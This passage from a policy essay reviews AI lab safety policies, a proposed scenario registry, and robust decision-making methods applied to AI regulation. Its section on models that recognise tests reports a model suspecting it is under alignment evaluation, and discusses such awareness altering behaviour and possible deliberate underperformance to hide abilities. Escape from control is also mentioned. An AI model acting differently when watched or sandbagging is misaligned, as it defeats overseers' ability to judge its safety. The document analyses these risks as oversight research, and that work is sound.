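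Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. This rule is clearer than most of the company's thresholds because anyone with access to the records could check whether staff had followed it.

Fourteen days is short, however. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, even though the driver should stop. The company's older models can also continue the research during the wait. The wait is most useful if staff test the new model during it and are prepared to extend it if they find problems, but two weeks of testing can miss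 a lot.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI's policy has two main levels, High and Critical. Under its April 2025 version, a model would be Critical for cybersecurity if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard.

OpenAI has since given this rating to two models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) supported the rating in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026). Both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for the newer one. An earlier OpenAI model had never broken in. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models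 extra access at the start.

The public can use both models, with safeguards, despite their Critical rating. Releasing them was consistent with OpenAI's 2025 rule if the company had worked out a Critical standard by then and met it. But outsiders who expected Critical to mean "too dangerous to release" were wrong, and should plan for such models to be widely available.

In cybersecurity, too, a signpost gave some warning. In April 2026 a model beat AISI's smaller, weakly defended test network for the first time, and by the end of the year two models had beaten the hardest one. A bank that took the April result as a trigger would have had several months to fix its systems.

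### Models that recognise a test

AISI also found a problem with the tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

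A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic looked for this by having an investigator examine the model's internal workings in each transcript of its automated audits, and a judge score the findings. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the judge linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer than it was, or by how much.

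Passing a safety test is much weaker evidence that a model is safe if dangerous models can recognise the test. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a model would behave dangerously in real use, and their test passes every harmless model and 10% of dangerous ones. A pass then lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to about 1%. If dangerous models usually recognise the test and behave well, so that 80% of them pass, a pass lowers the chance only to about 8%.

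A failed test is still informative, because a harmless model has no reason to fail. The problem is therefore worst for a plan that permits going ahead whenever no bad result appears.

The 96% figure comes from tests of how a model behaves, while most thresholds concern what it can do. A model that notices a test would still have to perform badly on purpose to hide an ability. AISI's network results can't be an example of this, since the models succeeded. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists stronger hidden abilities and more widespread awareness of tests among the limits of its analysis.

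Companies can also use signposts that don't depend on a test, such as incidents in real use or the measured pace of research. A model can't distort these simply by recognizing that it is being tested, but they show a danger only once it has begun. RAND's Army team had the same difficulty with long-range weapons. A company needs both test-based signposts and these, and should investigate when they conflict.

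### What one company's policy can't do

Even a perfect test would tell only one company when to act. Mengesha's paper, which appeared in March 2026, argues that these policies are good at controlling decisions within a single company but poor at helping the industry and governments adapt to a shock. (It describes them as containing firm commitments to halt, which Anthropic had largely dropped a month earlier.)

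An AI model might copy itself out of a company's computers but be unable to improve itself. The company's cloud provider, its competitors and several governments would each have to decide how to respond, perhaps without knowing the others' plans. A cyberattack that disrupts safety systems in biological laboratories would combine hazards that companies' safety policies treat separately.

Mengesha thinks companies underinvest in preparing for such events because they pay for the preparation but share the benefits with everyone. Uncertainty makes this worse. In experiments based on climate change, groups of players can avert a disaster if together they contribute enough money. When they don't know how much is enough, contributions collapse, even among players who want to cooperate. AI companies have the same problem if nobody knows which level of capability is dangerous.

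The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, operators of essential infrastructure and government agencies would each file their planned responses, the triggers for acting, and the resources they had set aside. The registry would be used to find gaps and incompatible plans. Companies with good plans might get easier access to public computing power or government contracts, and a company that failed to act when its own trigger was met could forfeit a bond.

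The registry would have been useful when OpenAI's models reached Critical. Electricity companies could have committed in advance, through the registry, to disconnecting certain control systems from the internet, and OpenAI could have committed to warning them before release. The registry would also address the fear that waiting is pointless because rivals won't wait, since each company could see what the others had promised.

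Nobody has tried the idea, however, and Mengesha expects companies to resist writing down triggers that limit their freedom. A filed plan can also go unused, as the Army and the British health department found. The registry would need regular drills and an authority strong enough to collect the bonds.

### Telling revision from loosening

A good plan changes when the evidence does, so Anthropic's eight changes to its policy since 2023 are not a fault in themselves. But a company under commercial pressure can describe almost any weakening of its policy as a response to new evidence.

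| Change | Reason Anthropic gave | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024: full tests after six months of improvements to a model, instead of three | Frequent testing left too little time to improve the tests | Revision, at the price of less warning |
| May 2025: security standard excludes sophisticated insiders | Theft adds little to the risk from weapons | Unclear, because the standard was about to apply |
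| February 2026: no promise to pause alone | Rivals would carry on | Loosening |
| April 2026: an independent trust can request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | None needed | Tightening |
| July 2026: research threshold requires faster overall progress | The old wording could cover progress that was not accelerating | Revision |
| November 2026: training delay and 14-day wait | Safety work needs time to catch up | Tightening |

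The reason for a change is the best guide to whether it is justified. The Environment Agency moved the deadline for raising London's river walls because of how rising tides would affect the Thames Barrier. A company can similarly relax its safeguards if it learns that a danger is smaller than it feared, but the expense of safeguards is not evidence about the danger.

A company's later actions can also help show why it changed a threshold. In July, Anthropic made the research threshold harder to meet in one case. Four months later, it declared that it had crossed the threshold, before any single model had clearly done so. This suggests that it probably didn't rewrite the definition to avoid the consequences, although the consequences were by then fairly mild.

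The February change is the hardest to classify because rivals' behaviour does affect how much good a pause would do. It counts as loosening here mainly because Anthropic acted before the condition it feared had occurred, and because the new promises depend heavily on what competitors do. Someone who thinks a promise no company could keep is worse than no promise might reasonably call it revision.

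Public records make these judgments possible. Anthropic publishes a list of changes with each version of its policy. It now also sets dated safety goals, which it says it will try not to weaken just because it can't meet them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 to get around its own weapons classifiers as effectively as all the outside hackers in its reward programme combined, by 1 January 2027. On 19 October it reported that it had met the goal on 6 October, after comparing the two sets of results. The company graded itself and may have set an easy target, but outsiders can see what it promised and when.

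A company could make it harder to disguise a loosening of its safety policy by writing the conditions for loosening into the policy. Anthropic, for example, might say it will lower a safeguard only if a named kind of rival model has been on sale without that safeguard for a month and an outside reviewer agrees. It could also say that a weaker threshold never applies to a model already in training, so that it would have to decide whether to relax a rule before knowing which of its models would benefit. It could still abandon these conditions as easily as it abandoned the promise to pause, unless a law or contract held it to them.

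## Robust decision-making applied to AI policy

Anthropic chose a six-week training delay and a 14-day wait, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. An RDM analyst would test figures like these in thousands of modelled futures to find the conditions under which each falls short, as the Colorado team did with its packages of water projects. Nobody seems to have published such a study of an AI policy. There are proposals for one, a few theoretical models that cover part of the work, and a forecasting model that can estimate a delay's effects.

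### Proposals and partial attempts

In 2024 Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies catastrophic risks from AI, argued that forecasts were too unreliable to plan with on their own and that researchers should test strategies in several scenarios. Its review of earlier work shows how quickly the number of scenarios can grow. Hua and Belfield studied how well the European Union could enforce competition law as AI develops. Their factors, such as the number of leading developers, combine into 486 scenarios, so they examined almost every factor separately. Kilian and colleagues listed 14 factors with 47 possible values between them, which makes 15,116,544 combinations, too many for an analyst to examine one by one.

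Looking at factors separately is quicker but can mislead. For example, AGI in 20 years may seem preferable to AGI in five because it leaves more time to prepare, but the earlier date could be better if AI turns out to be easy to make safe. Kilian and colleagues kept the combinations of factors and used experts' forecasts to reduce them to four scenarios, so the scenarios are only as reliable as the forecasts.

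A computer could check all 15 million. Contributors to online forums on AI safety have proposed building a general model of AI politics that think tanks could adapt and run tens of thousands of times. Nobody seems to have built it, and any mistakes in a shared model would affect every think tank that used it.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, is the closest thing to an RDM study of AI. It models a company that divides its computing power among research that makes AI more capable, safety research, and serving customers, with starting shares of 50%, 5% and 45%. A regulator wants more computing power for safety, but it can reduce service to customers only by a limited amount and can't delay any milestone by more than a year. It also has to fix the shares before it knows how well safety research works.

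Gan considered 13 possibilities for how safety research works. In some it is less productive, or its lessons carry over poorly to stronger models, and in others it also makes AI more capable. For each possibility, Gan calculated how much higher the probability of catastrophe would be under each division of the computing power than under the best one. This difference is a form of regret, and the regulator picks the division whose greatest regret across the 13 possibilities is smallest.

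In the ten cases where safety research doesn't make AI more capable, the regulator's ignorance adds at most 0.28 percentage points of risk. When safety research does make AI more capable, this added risk, or regret, can reach 5.9 points if customers can use the computing power the company frees after finishing its capability research. Finding out beforehand whether safety research also advances capability would reduce that worst regret to zero, but finding out whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it.

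The recommended division is robust but not safe. In Gan's main scenario the probability of catastrophe is 75% if the company changes nothing, and the best fixed division that the regulator can afford lowers it only to about 58%. (Gan presents the 75% as a judgement to reason from, not an estimate.)

Gan also asks whether the extra computing power should come from customers or from capability research. The answer doesn't depend on the probability of catastrophe, the number people argue about most, and stays the same if that probability drops from 75% to 25%. But it does depend on how much computing power capability research already uses. Above about 64%, the extra should come from that research, however much customers could use. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 62% of its 2025 spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers, as did at least 73% in the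 first half of 2026. Those figures include free users, so they overstate research, but the right answer may have changed within a year.

It also depends on how quickly extra service loses its value to customers, which Gan calls a choice about valuation. Gan varied these factors separately but left them out of the 13 possibilities, so the small regrets don't show that the regulator can ignore them. Thirteen cases are also very few for RDM, and Gan tested fixed divisions in that exercise, not ones that change when a signpost appears.

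*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) takes a more abstract approach that needs no list of futures. It models a developer who learns about a new technology both by using it on a larger scale and by waiting. The paper proves that an adjustable cap on how fast the technology can grow gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the learning process turns out to be. This cap is also the only such rule that a regulator can keep to without having bound itself in advance. Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause suggests that this property is valuable, but the paper models only one developer's choices, and Anthropic gave up its promise because of rivals.

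Climate researchers have gone further because they have tested models. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) finds the best emissions policy for each of many versions of the world, then scores each policy in the versions it was not designed for. Each policy gets 100 regret scores, and the most robust policy is the one whose highest score is lowest. As the title indicates, planning this way favours faster cuts in emissions. The study also ranks policies by average regret, a useful check because a single extreme version of the world can determine the highest score.

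### What a six-week delay buys

The AI Futures Project has a model, which anyone can run online, that estimates when AI will reach several milestones. On 1 December 2026, the day after Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, the group's Eli Lifland published *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), which estimates what that delay and other measures would achieve. Its figures are medians from wide ranges. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a companion proposal, covers a stricter measure.

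| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Start one model's pretraining six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for capability research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Wait 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
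| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| Limit capability research to 15% of computing power, from January 2027 | An "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself | About a year |

The six weeks cause a delay of only two or three days because Anthropic continues the rest of its research in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The shorter 14-day wait has a larger effect because the estimate assumes the company applies it to every new model until AI has automated the work. Some of the delay presumably builds up, since each model helps to develop the next.

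The estimate measures only time. The safety work that Anthropic plans for those six weeks could be worth doing even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later than they otherwise would. But the estimate suggests that the delay would give governments little or no extra time to prepare.

An RDM analyst would also use the same model to find out whether there are futures in which six weeks matters much more than the median of two to three days suggests, and what those futures have in common. The model may already be good enough to answer this, but nobody has published the answer. In a related post, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compare two kinds of policy directly. They judge limits on computing power to be about as good as rules that keep new models out of research, or slightly better. Since the difference is small, they would push for whichever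 is easier to get adopted.

### A worked example

Suppose a government is choosing between three strategies for AI. If it **waits**, it adds no new rules. If it **commits now**, it requires licences for the most capable systems and pays to protect power grids and hospitals. Under the **staged plan**, it drafts the rules and trains the inspectors now, but brings the rules into force only when a trigger shows that AI is speeding up AI research.

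The figures below are invented losses that combine harm from AI with the cost of the policy.

| Strategy | AI slows down | Steady progress | Take-off | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 20 | 100 | 60 |
| Commit now | 30 | 25 | 40 | 30 |
| Staged plan | 10 | 15 | 55 | 15 |

Waiting is best if AI slows down, and committing now is best in a take-off, where committing loses 40. The staged plan loses 55 in a take-off, 15 more than the best strategy, and this regret of 15 is its largest in any scenario. A planner who wants to minimize maximum regret would choose the staged plan.

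This result depends on the trigger firing in time. If it fires too late, the government brings in its rules after much of the damage, and the staged plan loses 95 in a take-off. Its greatest regret is then 55, so committing now becomes the better choice, with a greatest regret of 30. The trigger could easily fire too late, since Anthropic has admitted that it noticed an earlier acceleration only after it had happened.

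If each month of lateness adds 5 to the loss, the staged plan's loss reaches 70 when the trigger is three months late, and its greatest regret then equals that of committing now. By this measure, the staged plan is the wrong choice if there is a take-off and the trigger comes "too late", meaning more than three months late. An analyst can find this condition by hand when there are three futures, but with thousands an algorithm would find it through scenario discovery.

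A condition like this changes what the government needs to find out, and the philosopher Casey Helgeson thinks this is the main contribution of such methods. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson 2018) describes a study of the reservoirs that supply Boston. The researchers chose a standard, that the system should have a 95% chance of meeting demand in any year, and worked out which combinations of temperature and rainfall would make it fail. They could then ask climate scientists only whether the region was likely to reach those conditions, which is easier to answer than a request for a full forecast.

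The government could similarly ask whether its trigger could be more than three months late, rather than when AGI will arrive. That is still hard to answer, but officials could start with how long companies and testers took to notice and report past accelerations. Helgeson points out that such simple divisions group very different outcomes together. A trigger that is four months late and one that is a year late both count as failures, though the second would do far more damage.

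The table can also show how likely a take-off must be to justify committing now. Suppose AI will not slow down, and let $p$ be the probability of a take-off. The expected loss from committing now is $25(1-p)+40p$, or $25+15p$. For the staged plan it is $15+40p$ if the trigger works and $15+80p$ if it fires too late. Committing now is therefore better when

$$p>\frac{10}{25}=40\%\quad\text{(trigger in time)},\qquad p>\frac{10}{65}\approx15\%\quad\text{(trigger too late)}.$$

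Officials who put the probability of a take-off at 5% and 12% would both choose the staged plan, so they don't need to settle which estimate is right. An official who puts it at 25% should choose the staged plan only if the trigger has at least a 62.5% chance of firing in time. If AI progress might also slow down, the 40% and 15% thresholds rise and the 62.5% threshold falls, because committing now does badly in a slowdown.

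Real proposals resemble the staged plan. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, suggests setting thresholds for risky kinds of automated AI research. If a company passed one, the government would encourage it to move resources into spreading the benefits of AI or making research automation safer. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof argues that nobody can time a pause precisely and prefers brakes that governments can tighten or loosen, such as caps that rise at an adjustable rate. With such brakes, a late trigger in the example would do less harm because some braking would already have begun.

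RDM can't supply the futures, the model or the losses. Each of them can change the winner.

- **The futures:** Suppose AI progresses steadily but a system escapes human control. A trigger based on the speed of research would never fire. If waiting loses 90 in this future, committing now 35 and the staged plan 85, the staged plan's greatest regret is 50, and committing now wins.
- **The model:** The staged plan's loss of 55 assumes that rules in force during a take-off would work. If companies could move their research abroad, it might be much higher.
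- **The losses:** Someone who thinks strict rules would do little harm to the economy might put the cost of committing now in a slowdown at 12 instead of 30. Its greatest regret would then be 12, below the staged plan's 15.

### Robust choice and expected value

The traditional advice for a government in this position is to make its best guess at the probabilities and choose the strategy with the lowest expected loss. The philosopher John Broome recommends this for climate policy, even though he accepts that the evidence doesn't settle the probabilities. Advocates of RDM reply that a plan that looks best on one guess may be disastrous on another that is equally consistent with the evidence. They usually prefer a strategy that does well enough across most plausible futures. Philosophers call this robust satisficing, where "to satisfice" means to accept an option that is good enough.

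Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, examine whether this rule is justified. They argue that it needs a record of success if it is only a practical rule of thumb, and an argument if it is a principle of rational choice. The methods are too new to have such a record for policies whose effects last decades or centuries.

Their main worry is that the rule implicitly brings probabilities back in. Saying that a plan does well in "most" futures requires counting them, and counting each future once is much the same as treating them as equally likely. Suppose the government regards any loss up to 50 as good enough. The staged plan then passes in two of the three futures, failing only in take-off. If an analyst splits take-off into one future led by America and one led by China, with the same losses, the plan passes in two of four, although nothing about the world has changed.

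RDM can also compare plans across many sets of probabilities instead of many futures, and Mogensen and Thorstad see a possible reply in that case. Some philosophers think that the right response to poor evidence is to have no exact probabilities. If so, none of the sets is the correct one, and counting them implies nothing about which is likely to be correct. This reply does not work for counting futures, because exactly one of them will happen. RDM's advocates also often describe the probabilities as unknown, which suggests that they think there is a correct set.

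Comparing strategies by their greatest regret avoids the counting problem, since splitting the take-off future in two leaves each strategy's greatest regret unchanged. But the most extreme future can then determine the choice, however unlikely it is.

Another objection is that a plan can count as good enough even when another plan does better in every future. A plan with losses of 35, 30 and 45 would stay within the limit of 50 in all three futures, though committing now would lose less in each. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest using "good enough" only as a first filter, then discarding any plan that another beats in every future.

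They also compare the rule to an election in which each set of probabilities votes. If 60% of voters want a carbon tax with subsidies and 40% want only the tax, the combined policy wins. But if the ballot offers two versions of the combined policy, its supporters may split evenly, and the tax alone would win. Approval voting, where people vote for every option they find acceptable, avoids this problem, and a robust satisficing rule works the same way.

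However, this defence works only if an option's acceptability doesn't depend on the other options. RDM analysts usually define acceptability by regret, which does depend on them. Suppose someone adds a total ban on advanced AI to the table, with losses of 80 in a slowdown, 70 with steady progress and 10 in a take-off. Nobody would choose the ban, because its greatest regret is 80. But it lowers the best available loss in a take-off from 40 to 10, which raises the staged plan's greatest regret from 15 to 45. The greatest regret of committing now stays at 30, so adding the ban changes the choice from the staged plan to committing now.

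Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend setting a fixed limit on losses instead of using regret, especially for global catastrophes. If the Earth became uninhabitable and no available policy could have prevented it, regret would be zero, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe. The RAND researchers who devised RDM had defended regret because it helps leaders choose plans that won't look foolish later. Leaders do want this, but it seems a weak reason when the danger is a disaster that would leave few people alive to judge them.

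Using a fixed limit creates disagreement over where to set it. In the example, committing now and the staged plan both pass with a limit of 60, but only committing now passes in every future with a limit of 50. Mogensen and Thorstad concede that approval voting may not be better than every other voting system, and they reach no firm verdict.

Their objections count more against the rule than against RDM as planners can use it, because RDM is meant to show planners the trade-offs and leave the choice to them. A minister who learns that the staged plan fails when its trigger is more than three months late can use that fact whatever decision rule she prefers, and one who trusts expected value can use the thresholds of 40% and 15%.

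### Who chooses the futures

RDM analysts can run many futures, but someone must still choose which factors the model includes and how far each can vary. Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early study of climate policy in which Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology, and a combination of both. They used an algorithm to select 1,611 futures from a much larger set. In RDM, analysts then search the full set for counterexamples to the recommendation. This search guards against an unlucky selection, but not against a danger left out of the model, such as AI that escapes control during steady progress.

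People with an interest in the result can also choose the futures. A company that opposes licensing could propose a future in which AI is about to cure most cancers and rules delay it, with a loss of 300 for committing now. If strategies are judged by their greatest regret, that one future could rule out committing now. Excluding it would look biased, but including it without comment would let whoever imagines the most extreme future decide the outcome. It is better to include it and calculate how likely it would have to be to change the choice.

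In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) writes about the 75 years of unprecedented growth in human activity and its effects on the planet. He thinks some transformation of society is now inevitable and is sure to surprise both experts and decision-makers. Under such conditions, the predictions that experts usually contribute can undermine trust and lead to worse decisions. He recommends using several models instead of one, continuing to learn, and working out robust solutions with the people affected. He believes this approach can repair the broken conversation among experts, decision-makers and the public.

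The point about predictions applies well to AI, since readers who took 2027 as a firm date may trust the next forecast less. If a ministry, a trade union and an AI company each contributed the future they feared most, they could at least see whether one plan worked in all three. It is much less certain that this would restore trust, since two of the Colorado River states that worked on a joint RDM study are now in court over who should take less water.

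### Models that go out of date

AI may also change faster than anyone can build a model of it. The Colorado study took nearly three years, and most of the AI systems that matter now, in December 2026, did not exist three years ago. Even specialists seem to struggle with this. According to *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025), the AI Futures Project's new model predicted full automation of programming three to five years later than its previous one, largely because the new model assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. Within about three months, the project had moved its forecasts earlier again.

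An RDM analyst would be less troubled by this than a forecaster. If the model already covered arrival dates from 2027 to 2040, a revision from 2029 to 2028 would not change the list of conditions under which a plan fails. The government in the example would only have to reconsider how likely those conditions were.

An existing model can also be used to produce estimates quickly, as Lifland did within a day of Amodei's announcement. AI is making models easier to build. Gan, for example, used Anthropic's Claude to help check the algebra and write the simulation code. A government that waited for a crisis before building a model would probably be too late, but a small team could keep a simple one ready and rerun it whenever a new policy or result appeared.

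New values are easy to add to a model, but adding a new kind of event means rewriting it. For example, a model in which companies race one another can't show what happens if the government takes them over, as Csaba Tóth thought it might. Planners would have to check the model's structure as well as its numbers, perhaps by asking outsiders what it leaves out, as Dewar recommends for lists of assumptions.

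Thomas Larsen, who led the writing of *AI 2040*, has a different reason to doubt plans meant to fit many futures. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) finds most proposals for managing advanced AI too abstract to judge and would like to see many competing, concrete scenarios.

This criticism applies to RDM too. A computer run gives precise numbers but includes only the behaviour its modellers specified. Anyone writing the Colorado simulation as a story would have had to explain who the basin manager was and why seven states obeyed that manager.
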